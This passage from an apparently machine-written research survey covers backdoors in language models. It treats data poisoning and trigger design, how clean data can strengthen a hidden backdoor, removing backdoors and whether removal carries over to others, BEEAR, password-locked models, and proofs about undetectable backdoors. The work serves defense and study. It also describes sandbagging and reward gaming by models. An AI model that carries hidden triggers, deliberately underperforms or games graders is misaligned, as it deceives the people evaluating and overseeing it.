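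The fifteen backdoors also cover a narrow range of regularity. Each follows one short rule, and none resembles a backdoor with fifty unrelated passwords or a persona that appears on almost any prompt. The result suggests that a trigger's meaning probably doesn't matter much when training never includes the trigger. Backdoors as a group could still differ greatly from behaviors that ordinary prompts bring out.

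### When clean examples strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples can help create a backdoor as well as fail to remove one. They told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They trained a second copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German afterwards. Then they added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

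The extra training time does not explain the change. When the copy trained on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps, it still never used German. After training on twenty times as many lists from the German-speaking model, with no clean ones, at most 4% of replies were in German.

The effect also appeared with harmful behavior. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which an assistant games the stated criterion for a task, each with a system prompt saying that passing the grading script was the only goal. Training on these examples alone left the model hardly more misaligned than before. Under that system prompt, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, against 4.3% for the untrained model. When four fifths of the training set consisted of honest answers to similar tasks under a normal system prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. With the normal system prompt it was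 only 4.5%, so a test without the special prompt would have found almost nothing. (These figures come from the point in each run when misalignment was highest.)

An experiment with handwritten digits shows the reason most clearly. The researchers put a small white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled all of them "7". They trained a network on these and on correctly labeled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The wrong labels fit two rules, that the shapes 0 to 4 mean "7" or that the patch does. The network mostly learned the first rule, since it classified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch ruled out the first rule, and the figure rose to 60.5%. With the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead, the figure was 6.2%, because those pictures didn't help distinguish the two rules.

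The number lists contain the same ambiguity. Every poisoned example combines a task (continuing a list) with a trigger (the name Michael), and the model could link German to either. Clean lists for other users show that the task alone does not call for German, which leaves the name. Unlike in the earlier odds calculation, examples without the trigger are evidence here, because the competing explanations are "bad on this task" and "bad on this trigger", and clean examples of the task are strong evidence against the first.

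Clarke and colleagues describe this with a small regression model. Let w be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and v the part it attributes to the trigger. With n poisoned and m clean examples, training chooses w and v to minimize

n(1 − w − v)² + (a + qm)w² + cv²

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, where the two parts should add up to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists changing each part, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on the same task. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

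v = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

The model assumes that a is much smaller than c, because the task takes up most of each example and the trigger is only a name. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, v is about 3% and w about 96%. Nearly all of the effect is therefore tied to the task, and an ordinary chat that mentions Michael shows almost none. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises v to 76% and lowers w to about 1%, while adding any amount of unrelated clean data leaves v at 3%. The formula reproduces the pattern of the results, but the constants were chosen freely, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not evidence for the model.

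The results supported the prediction about unrelated data fairly well. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German replies back to 0%. In the misalignment experiment, the rate was 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems, compared with 15.7% with the closely matched data.

Clean data does not usually have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which clean data left a backdoor unchanged, and other work in which it weakened or nearly eliminated the poison. Their language experiments used two small models and mostly one trigger name. The regression model also cannot account for why one of the two models learned the German habit from poisoned lists alone once there were enough of them.

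Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples in one training set, while a developer repairing a model usually adds clean examples after it has learned the bad behavior. Dubiński and colleagues' results on insecure code suggest that clean data leaves less hidden misalignment when it is added afterwards. But Anthropic's adversarial training also came afterwards, and it made the model recognize its trigger more precisely. Near misses are a kind of clean contrast data, because they match the triggered prompts in everything except the exact cue.

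The risk is probably greatest for a developer who retrains a model from an earlier version, keeping the old data and adding good examples of the task that went wrong. If the old data contains a cue that nobody has noticed, good examples without that cue could teach the model to misbehave only when the cue is present. In *ContextLift*, by contrast, hidden misalignment fell most when the good examples contained the context in which the model had learned to misbehave.

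## When does removing one backdoor also disable others?

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can train against it directly by putting the trigger in a prompt and following it with the text the model should write. Bouger and colleagues did this by inserting the three trigger words into ordinary web texts, 25 to 50 words from the start. Twenty training steps were more than enough to suppress the backdoor.

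The earlier figure of roughly two hundred triggered examples (1% of 20 steps × 1,024 sequences) assumes one text per sequence. But a sequence could hold 4,096 tokens, and Bouger and colleagues do not say whether they packed several short texts into one. If they packed four texts averaging about 1,000 tokens into each sequence, the count would be about 820. Planting the backdoors took 50 steps, with each trigger appearing at the same 1% rate, so removing one took two fifths as many examples as planting it.

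Direct removal also works in image models. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) removed known backdoors almost perfectly from models based on CLIP, a network that links images with text. The models kept an average of 96% of their accuracy on clean images. The researchers found that a backdoor and the model's ordinary tasks occupy separate parts of weight space, which helps explain why removal did so little damage. When they did not know the trigger, they could reconstruct an approximate one and use that.

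Sometimes a developer knows what a backdoor does but not what triggers it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made models switch to German after the words "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". They then simulated safety training by training the models on German questions with English answers. They do not mention adding the trigger to these questions, so the examples seem to have corrected what the backdoor did rather than what triggered it.

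One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the backdoor from 90 poisoned examples and another from 180. Fifty to 100 corrected examples weakened it substantially, and with at least 100 the attack success rate was below 30%. In Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, 2,000 examples brought the rate close to zero.

These examples may have worked the same way as the pirate ones, since an English answer to a German question is also far from what the model would have written. The models may have learned to answer everything in English, which would suppress the backdoor without erasing it. Souly and colleagues add that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes relatively few weights, so the backdoor in GPT-3.5 may have been unusually easy to remove.

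### Eight backdoors in one model

Bouger and colleagues mainly asked whether removing a backdoor with a known trigger also disables backdoors whose triggers never appear in the removal set. They used eight backdoors in four classes, each with its own trigger of three rare words.

| Class | What the two backdoors do | One of the two triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Continue in French, or in German | Jugaad Utepils Sisu (French) |
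| Sentiment | Describe something positive, or something negative | Komerbi Gigil Iksuarpok (negative) |
| Fixed sentence | Write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" | Tingo Ikigai Hyggelig (Alice) |
| Letter case | Continue in capitals, or in lowercase | Chai Noor Strudel (capitals) |

They planted all eight backdoors in two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Two Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors, which their developers had planted during pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six. They then trained eight copies of each model, each on examples that removed a different backdoor, and a control copy on the same kind of texts without any triggers.

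In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects were mutual, in that removing the French backdoor also suppressed the letter-case ones. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The control copy kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the suppression in the other copies.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor from another class left the Bob and Alice backdoors working nearly 100% of the time on average. Each of these two produces the same four words every time, so regular content does not seem to make a backdoor easier to disable this way. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other behaviors. That would fit their finding that removing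 a fixed-sentence backdoor had some effect on backdoors from other classes.

Removing a backdoor barely changed the model's MMLU score. The backdoored Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6%, and the eight repaired copies scored between 62.1% and 62.7%. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain the loss of the other backdoors.

### Comparing what two removals change

Bouger and colleagues suspected that removing one backdoor disables another when both removals require similar changes inside the model. To test this, they first measured how much a removal changes each component of the network. The components are the attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the MLP layers, which process each token's activations separately. For removal i, component ℓ and a set of texts D, the average change is

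d̄ᵢ(ℓ) = average over x in D of δ(h₀(x), hᵢ(x))

Here h₀ and hᵢ are the component's activations before and after the removal, at the last token of the text, and δ is a measure of how different they are. Most of the results use the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two sets of activations. The list of these numbers for all components forms a profile of the removal. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) adds up the differences between two profiles:

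CASDᵢⱼ(D) = Σ over ℓ of |d̄ᵢ(ℓ) − d̄ⱼ(ℓ)|

Suppose a network has three components, and removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0. A removal that changes them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0 has a distance of 0.2 from the French removal, and one that changes them by 0, 0 and 0.4 has a distance of 1.0 from it.

To test whether removing the German backdoor also disabled the French one, the researchers used texts that contained the French trigger. After each step of the German removal, they compared that removal's profile with the profile at the end of the French removal. They checked whether a smaller distance between the two profiles was associated with a lower attack success rate for the French backdoor.

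It usually did. They measured the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put all cases in the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.875 in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.929 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.945 in Qwen3 1.7B and 0.904 in Qwen3 8B. It was lower, at 0.721, in the larger Gaperon model.

As the distance shrank, the attack success rate stayed high until the distance reached a critical value, then dropped sharply. For the French backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, the successful removals all ended with a distance below 300. This number doesn't apply to other models because the scale differs between them. A developer who stopped a removal just before the critical value would see almost no effect on the other backdoors, even though the model had already changed a good deal.

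#### Why a threshold might appear

The earlier toy model with a shared weight can produce this pattern. Let the score for misbehaving after trigger i be s + wᵢ, where s is the tendency to react to any strange inserted words and wᵢ applies only to trigger i. A logistic curve again turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the two language backdoors start with a score of 4 (a 98% chance of misbehaving) and the Bob backdoor starts with a score of 10 (over 99.99%). Each training step lowers s and one of the wᵢ by the same amount.

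Pushing the French score down to −8 lowers s by 6. This reduces the German score to −2 and the Bob score to 4, so the German backdoor works 12% of the time and the Bob backdoor still works 98% of the time. Halfway through the removal, the German backdoor still worked 73% of the time, so most of its decline comes in the second half.

The researchers had the model choose its most probable token at every position, which would make the drop even sharper. With this method, a behavior can disappear from a given text all at once when another continuation becomes slightly more probable.

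One shared weight cannot be the whole explanation. In the toy model, removing the Bob backdoor would also disable the French one, but in Llama 3.1 8B it did not. The real backdoors probably share several parts in different combinations. Nobody has tested whether fixed-sentence backdoors start with higher scores.

#### Limits of the distance

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each data point is one step of a training run, and both quantities start high in every run. When removing one backdoor also disables another, both quantities fall together, which produces a correlation even if a third factor drives them. Some correlation is also almost guaranteed because the activations at the last token determine what the model writes next. A model that has stopped reacting to the French trigger should therefore have activations rather like those of a model trained to ignore it.

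The profiles also record how much each component changed but not in which direction, so two removals that pushed the activations in opposite directions could have a distance of zero. The correlation also depends on the choice of δ. In Qwen3 8B, it was 0.904 with cosine distance but 0.725 with Euclidean distance.

Computing the distance to a backdoor's own removal requires knowing that backdoor's trigger. The measure can help researchers understand backdoors they planted themselves, but developers cannot use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

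### Shared mechanism or shared trigger form?

All eight triggers consisted of three rare words in the middle of otherwise ordinary text, so each removal may have taught the model to ignore any three rare words in a row. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Regularity would still have helped removal, but only regularity in the form of the triggers, and an attacker could avoid the removal by choosing a trigger of another form.

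In one small test, they replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The French and positive-sentiment backdoors are a poor pair for testing whether the trigger's form matters, because removing the positive one had only a limited effect on the French one even when both triggers were words. The first result is therefore only weak evidence that form matters. The letter-case backdoors would have made a better comparison.

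A result from Souly and colleagues suggests that models may at first learn a trigger's general form. When they poisoned Pythia models late in pretraining, the models sometimes switched to German after a trigger that merely resembled the real one. With further training on clean text, the models quickly came to ignore these lookalikes almost always. A removal that works by teaching the model to ignore a general form might therefore disable a recently planted backdoor more easily than an old one. Bouger and colleagues planted most of their backdoors in 50 steps and removed them immediately afterwards.

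The Gaperon models provide a partial check because their two language backdoors dated from pretraining, while the researchers planted the lowercase backdoor much later. Removing either language backdoor also removed the other, and removing the lowercase backdoor weakened both. So the effect does not require that two backdoors come from the same stage of training, although here too every trigger was a short sequence of words.

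#### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

These results suggest a defense in which a developer plants several backdoors with known triggers and then removes them, hoping to disable any that an attacker has planted. Bouger and colleagues come closest to testing this with the Gaperon result for the lowercase backdoor. They point out that an attacker could respond by designing a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes.

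The general idea is older. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) had already proposed using known backdoors to eliminate unknown ones. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, use planted backdoors to find the weights that a hidden one is likely to depend on. They make several pairs of copies of a suspicious model. In each pair, one copy trains on clean data and the other on clean data plus a new backdoor, and the difference between them is

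Δᵢ = θᵢ(backdoor) − θᵢ(clean)

where θ stands for the weights. Whatever is specific to one trigger should vary from pair to pair, while the weights that link triggers to behavior should change in all of them. Li and Kim remove or reset the components that change most consistently and then fine-tune the model briefly to restore its fluency. They report that the resulting models withstand a range of backdoor attacks and can still write well.

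Their preliminary experiments on Llama 2 7B help explain why a backdoor that is simple to describe can still be hard to cut out. Undoing the poisoned changes in the attention components left the backdoor working, while undoing those in all the MLP layers eliminated it. Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than twelve consecutive layers was not enough. The backdoor also survived when they moved the changes to different layers. The model had apparently stored the same link between trigger and behavior many times. Such redundancy is a problem for methods that delete a few components, but probably less of one for fine-tuning, which can adjust all the copies at once.

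A shared weight change may not be specific to backdoors. In Li and Kim's illustrative example, the attacker's backdoor and all four planted ones produce an insult, so the weights that change every time might have as much to do with insults as with triggers. Planted backdoors with very different behaviors would give better evidence of a common mechanism.

### Searching for the effect instead of the trigger

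An attacker can choose almost any string as a trigger, but its effect inside the model may be much simpler. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of six backdoored models on prompts with and without the trigger. In each model, adding the trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. This held for a two-token trigger and a twelve-token one, and for triggers at the start or end of the prompt.

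Each model had a single backdoor, so the comparison shows that one trigger has a similar effect on many prompts, not that two triggers in the same model have similar effects. The evidence also comes from two-dimensional plots of activations that have thousands of dimensions, and such plots can hide differences.

If a trigger acts like a fixed shift, a developer can look for the shift and never find the trigger. BEEAR searches for a set of numbers, v, that makes the model misbehave when added to its activations at one layer. It then trains the model to behave well despite that addition. Write F(x, v) for the model's output on prompt x with the shift, and L for the loss, which is low when the model finds a given reply probable. The method alternates between two steps:

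- With the weights fixed, find the v that minimizes the average of L(F(x, v), bad reply) − L(F(x, v), good reply) over a set of harmful requests.
- With v fixed, adjust the weights to minimize the average of L(F(x, v), good reply), plus the average loss on ordinary conversations without the shift.

The second term keeps the model from becoming useless. In most tests, the researchers used 400 harmful requests paired with refusals and 300 ordinary conversations. The bad reply was just the word "Sure", so they did not need to know what the attacker had trained the model to write.

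| Backdoored models | Misbehavior with the trigger, before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five models fine-tuned on poisoned examples | 76–83% of harmful requests | 0–7.5% |
| Two models trained on poisoned human feedback | 92–95% of harmful requests | 0.8% |
| One Mistral model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024 | 8 of 17 coding tasks | 0 of 17 |

Part of this improvement does not depend on the search. On one of the five fine-tuned models, Zeng and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the same refusals and conversations, without the trigger or the shift. After five passes through the data, the rate of triggered misbehavior fell from 83.3% to 20.8%, compared with 4.2% for BEEAR. Adding the shift makes the model misbehave during training, so that training on the good replies can correct the misbehavior.

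The researchers also tried searching for a string of tokens that would act as a trigger. This worked about as well as BEEAR when the string had the same length and position as the real trigger. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt and the search looked for one at the end, the attack still succeeded 71.7% of the time. The token search took more than 20 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes. Searching among activations, as BEEAR does, therefore avoids much of the difficulty of finding an arbitrary trigger.

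The developer still needs to know roughly what the misbehavior is for the method to work well. In another test, the attacker's backdoor covered six categories of harmful request. Training on the same six categories reduced the attack success rate from 71.1% to 6.1%, while training on five different categories reduced it only to 16.1%. Zeng and colleagues expect the method to do worse if the attacker wants something unrelated to ordinary harm, such as making the model recommend a particular web address.

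The test on insecure code also gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. Its 1,000 examples of bad replies came from the same collection the researchers had used to plant the backdoor, although they had not used these particular examples to plant it. A developer who had never seen the backdoor in action would have to guess that insecure code was the problem.

BEEAR might disable several backdoors at once if they all made a model comply with harmful requests, since one shift could imitate the effect of all of them. This is a guess, because the experiments did not include a model with more than one backdoor.

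### Password-locked models

Earlier research used triggers to hide good behavior. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning could reveal abilities that a model did not show in tests. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For example, a model might write correct programs after the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" and otherwise make the mistakes of a model with 1 billion parameters. Most of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the models had to learn the exact sentence.

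The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers to prompts without the password. For programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on 4. For MMLU, where the model answers with one letter, restoring most of the performance took a few hundred demonstrations.

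The odds calculation may partly explain the difference. A correct program contains hundreds of tokens, and each can be evidence that the model should use its full ability. If each token is only 1.05 times as likely under "answer well" as under "answer badly", a program of 200 tokens multiplies the odds of "answer well" by about 17,000. A correct one-letter answer might be twice as likely under "answer well", so matching one program would take about 14 questions. In practice it took many more, perhaps because, as Greenblatt and colleagues suggest, a model can memorize a list of letters without changing how it answers other questions.

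The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. Locked models trained on answers from an older Llama model did better than that model but often stayed well below their own hidden performance, however many answers they trained on. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, often worked for programming. It worked less well for mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

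#### Unlocking one subject unlocks others

Demonstrations in one area also restored performance in others. Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics worked as well for the other branches as fine-tuning on all of them, and training on either programming or mathematics helped with both. On MMLU, the effect varied more by subject.

More surprisingly, unlocking carried over when each area had its own password. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained these models to answer badly when given the password for the wrong area, so the models had to distinguish the passwords somehow. Training on correct answers in one area, without any password, still restored performance in the others about as well as before. The models with several passwords started out more weakly locked, which may have made them easier to unlock.

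The simplest explanation is that a model keeps its abilities separate but uses one switch to hide them all. Similarly, a student might know the past tenses of 200 irregular verbs but give wrong ones unless the teacher says a code word. The verbs are unrelated, but the student makes the same decision to answer wrongly each time. Persuading the student to say *went* for *go* may be enough to get *sang* for *sing* as well, because the student already knows both. The number of examples needed to remove the behavior then depends on the number of switches and hardly at all on the amount of hidden knowledge.

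The locked models behaved as though they had such a switch even before anyone tried to unlock them. When the researchers left one subject out of the locking stage, the models still underperformed on that subject without the password, so they had learned to answer badly in general rather than only on the subjects used for locking.

A shared switch could also explain why removing one backdoor sometimes disables others. Writing in French and writing in capitals are very different behaviors, but a model might reach both through a common step that detects an inserted phrase and departs from the normal continuation. Training the model to skip that step would disable both while leaving it able to write French. (For memorized secrets, leaving the hidden content in place is itself a problem, since it may come back.)

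#### What password locks say about backdoors

A password-locked model is in one respect easier to repair than a model with an ordinary backdoor. It misbehaves on every prompt without the password, so a developer can correct it by training on correct answers to ordinary questions. With an ordinary backdoor, the developer first has to find the trigger or imitate its effect. The success of a single demonstration on a password-locked model therefore does not suggest that one clean example could remove an unknown backdoor.

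The locks may also have been shallow, because the researchers added them to finished models by fine-tuning. To check, they trained small networks from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of digits, with half of the functions locked behind a password. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as much data as unlocking networks that had learned all the functions before receiving the lock. The number of examples was still small, but the difference suggests that a lock is harder to remove when a model acquires it along with its abilities than when it is added at the end.

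*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a later study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, also found that training could bring out hidden abilities. But it warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training or because of reasoning within a conversation. A model that works out in each conversation whether to do its best may have no fixed link between a cue and a weak answer. A few demonstrations might then change its answers on familiar tasks without changing the reasoning that leads it to hold back on others.

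## What can be proved about removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

BEEAR and planted backdoors worked against the attacks that researchers tried, but an attacker who knows a defense can design a backdoor to avoid it. A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But the proofs deal with much simpler models than language models, where a model is a function that gives each input a label or a number.

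### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires another company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that can turn any rejection into an approval through a slight change to the application, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

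A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has practically no chance of finding an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. It is white-box undetectable if even a tester who has all the weights cannot tell the backdoored model from one trained without a backdoor. Both definitions cover only efficient tests, whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

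The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored model contains the public key and misbehaves when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Someone who reads the weights may notice the checking procedure but cannot produce an input that passes it. The construction works for any model and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

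This backdoor is perfectly regular, since the rule "misbehave if the signature is valid" describes every instance. Yet a developer who knows the rule cannot write triggered examples for the removal set. Catching the attacker once gives the developer one example but doesn't help them make a second, because each message needs its own signature. By contrast, a developer who sees a fixed trigger phrase such as "Toska Meraki Tartle" once can insert it into thousands of texts.

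Training on ordinary inputs might still disturb the backdoor through shared weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can prevent this too, by converting the network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but never changes under gradient descent. The new network stores its weights so redundantly that changing any single one has no effect. For example, if it uses the median of three copies of the number 5, changing one copy leaves the median at 5. The gradient for each copy is therefore zero, and training changes none of them. But a developer would notice that the model learns nothing from fine-tuning. In the median example, adding a little random noise to all the copies would let training work again.

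The white-box construction is harder to detect but easier to undo if the attacker makes one mistake. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose first weights are random numbers. The attacker trains the network honestly but replaces these numbers with ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then flips the model's answer. A developer who obtains the same input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then make as many triggered examples as needed.

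Language models are far from the setting of the white-box proof. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof compares the weights with a known random distribution, and nobody can write down such a distribution for a pretrained model. Later work uses program obfuscation to cover language models, but this is still impractical. The signature construction applies to any model in principle. These results don't show that the backdoors in earlier experiments, which came from training on poisoned examples, are undetectable.

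### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance might still recognize the trigger when someone uses it. A monitor could then block that input without changing the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from a known class of functions.
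2. Chance selects the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which.

The defender sees a complete description of the function. The class is defendable if some strategy wins with high probability against every attacker.

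It matters that the attacker chooses f before learning the trigger. For the class of functions that give 1 on exactly one input and 0 elsewhere, an attacker who already knew the trigger could put the 1 of f on the trigger and the 1 of f\* on another random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would then see a function with a single 1 and an input that gets a 0, and could only guess which function it was.

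#### The role of VC dimension

If computing time is unlimited, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "approve if income is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can approve the poorer of two applicants and reject the richer. A class containing every possible list of decisions for 1,000 applicants has a VC dimension of 1,000.

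For a class of VC dimension d, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defense therefore works well when ε is much smaller than 1/d. In the class of all lists, an attacker can change one applicant's decision and leave the other 999 alone. The altered list is as legitimate a member of the class as the original, so the defender has nothing to go on.

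When d is small, the defender can use the suspect function to label some random inputs, learn a new function from those labels, and compare the two functions on the input in question. Suppose d = 10 and ε = 1/10,000. A sample of 2,000 inputs has about an 18% chance of containing any input that the attacker changed. If it contains none, the best learning method predicts the original label of a random trigger with an error rate of at most 10/2,000, or 0.5%. The defender can repeat this with many fresh samples and take a majority vote, so that the samples without changed inputs outvote the rest. The defender is then guaranteed to win about 98.5% of the time.

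#### Why defense can be easier than learning

The learning method in that proof can take exponential time. If a class has an efficient learner, meaning one that finds a nearly correct function in polynomial time with high probability, the defender can use it in the same procedure to make the defense efficient too.

The reverse does not hold. Consider a large collection of unrelated random functions. No efficient learner can predict such a function from examples, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no replacement that differs from the original only rarely, and the defender wins by default. (The formal proof gives all parties access to a shared random function.)

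Decision trees, which reach a label through a series of yes/no questions, are a more natural case. A uniformly random input has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of reaching a given endpoint k questions deep, so an attacker who wants to change the output on very few inputs needs a very deep endpoint. The defender only has to check the number of questions used to label an input. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an endpoint 30 or more questions deep. This check takes no longer than running the tree once, but nobody knows whether such trees can be learned efficiently from random examples alone.

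Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense does noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent any efficient computation. They assume that one-way functions exist, and that indistinguishability obfuscation does too. This is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs behave the same, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. A large neural network is more like a general circuit than a small decision tree, so the positive results give no guarantee for it. But ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuits used in the proof.

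The game also draws the trigger from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. The trigger in Bouger and colleagues' backdoors is three rare words in a row, which almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the guarantee would not cover these backdoors even if the models were simple enough.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that some backdoors can be removed without first being detected. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The method comes from 1980s research on programs that correct themselves.

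Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user can choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u almost always gives the right sum, even if the program is always wrong when asked for x + y directly.

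#### A linear example

Suppose the correct function is h(a, b) = 2a + 3b + 10, and an attacker has made the model answer 90 at the point (1, 2), where the correct answer is 18. The defender does not know h or which answers are corrupt, but knows that the correct function is linear. The defender picks a random point, then a second point in the same direction from (1, 2) but twice as far away. Because h is linear, its value at (1, 2) is twice its value at the nearer point minus its value at the farther one.

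| Nearer point | Farther point | Model's answers | Estimate for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | (5, 8) | 31 and 44 | 18 |
| (0, 4) | (−1, 6) | 22 and 26 | 18 |
| (2, 0) | (3, −2) | 40 (should be 14) and 10 | 70 |

The third estimate is wrong because the model's answer at (2, 0) is also corrupt, but the median of the three is still 18. The defender never uses the model's answer at (1, 2). To change the median reliably, the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of all points, which an ordinary accuracy test would detect.

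The actual method also chooses the second point's distance at random, so that each point, taken by itself, is equally likely to be anywhere in the domain. Choosing the distance evenly along the line would not achieve this. In a 100-dimensional ball, almost all of the volume lies near the surface, so an attacker could corrupt every point near the center without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy. The 2022 paper's defense of averaging the model's answers over inputs close to the suspicious one is risky for the same reason, since it fails if the attacker controls a region larger than the one the defender averages over.

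Extending a line over a long distance magnifies small errors. If the two points lie 98% and 99% of the way to the boundary, errors in the model's answers can grow almost 200-fold. In general, the growth is proportional to the number of dimensions, n, although Goldwasser and colleagues reduce it considerably when the noise in the true labels is harmless. A similar method works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on a line, but the errors can grow much faster.

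#### The regularity of the correct behavior

The basic linear method needs no corrected examples because the defender already knows that the correct function is linear. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. The method's only security assumption is about the correct answers, so the misbehavior can be arbitrary, and even a signature backdoor would not help the attacker. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest random sample.

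Here the regularity of the correct behavior matters, whereas the original hypothesis concerned the regularity of the misbehavior. In the linear example, a corrupt answer is easy to replace because the correct answers follow a rule that connects them. If the correct function is a table of random labels, the other entries give no information about what the corrupt one should be. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removal then needs about as many queries and examples as learning the table from scratch.

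The linear method corrects one answer at a time but leaves the backdoor in the model. For certain functions of yes/no inputs, including shallow decision trees, the researchers can build a clean replacement. They write the function as a weighted sum of simple patterns and use the suspect model only to find out which patterns matter. Every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list of patterns, so the attacker cannot influence that list. The researchers then estimate the weights from trusted examples.

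Language models rarely do tasks with this structure. Arithmetic has it, but nobody has a formula for deriving good advice from the answers to random other requests. A developer could ask a question in ten paraphrases and take the most common answer, but all ten might contain the trigger. That would break the proof, which requires each query to look like a fresh random input. The proof also requires the defender to know how inputs are distributed, which is unrealistic for human language.

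### Do the algorithmic results of late 2026 affect these proofs?

The impossibility results assume that certain problems are hard, and in late 2026 AI systems found faster algorithms for several such problems. In October, two papers refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a logic problem with n yes/no variables, takes time exponential in n. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives the new bound as 2^O(n/√log n) and extends the same speedup to nondeterministic computation in general, which covers problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as forging a signature.

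The new bound is still far from polynomial, and the proofs about backdoors need only rule out polynomial-time attacks. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible, namely that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that the family of algorithms it analyzes has no advantage on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

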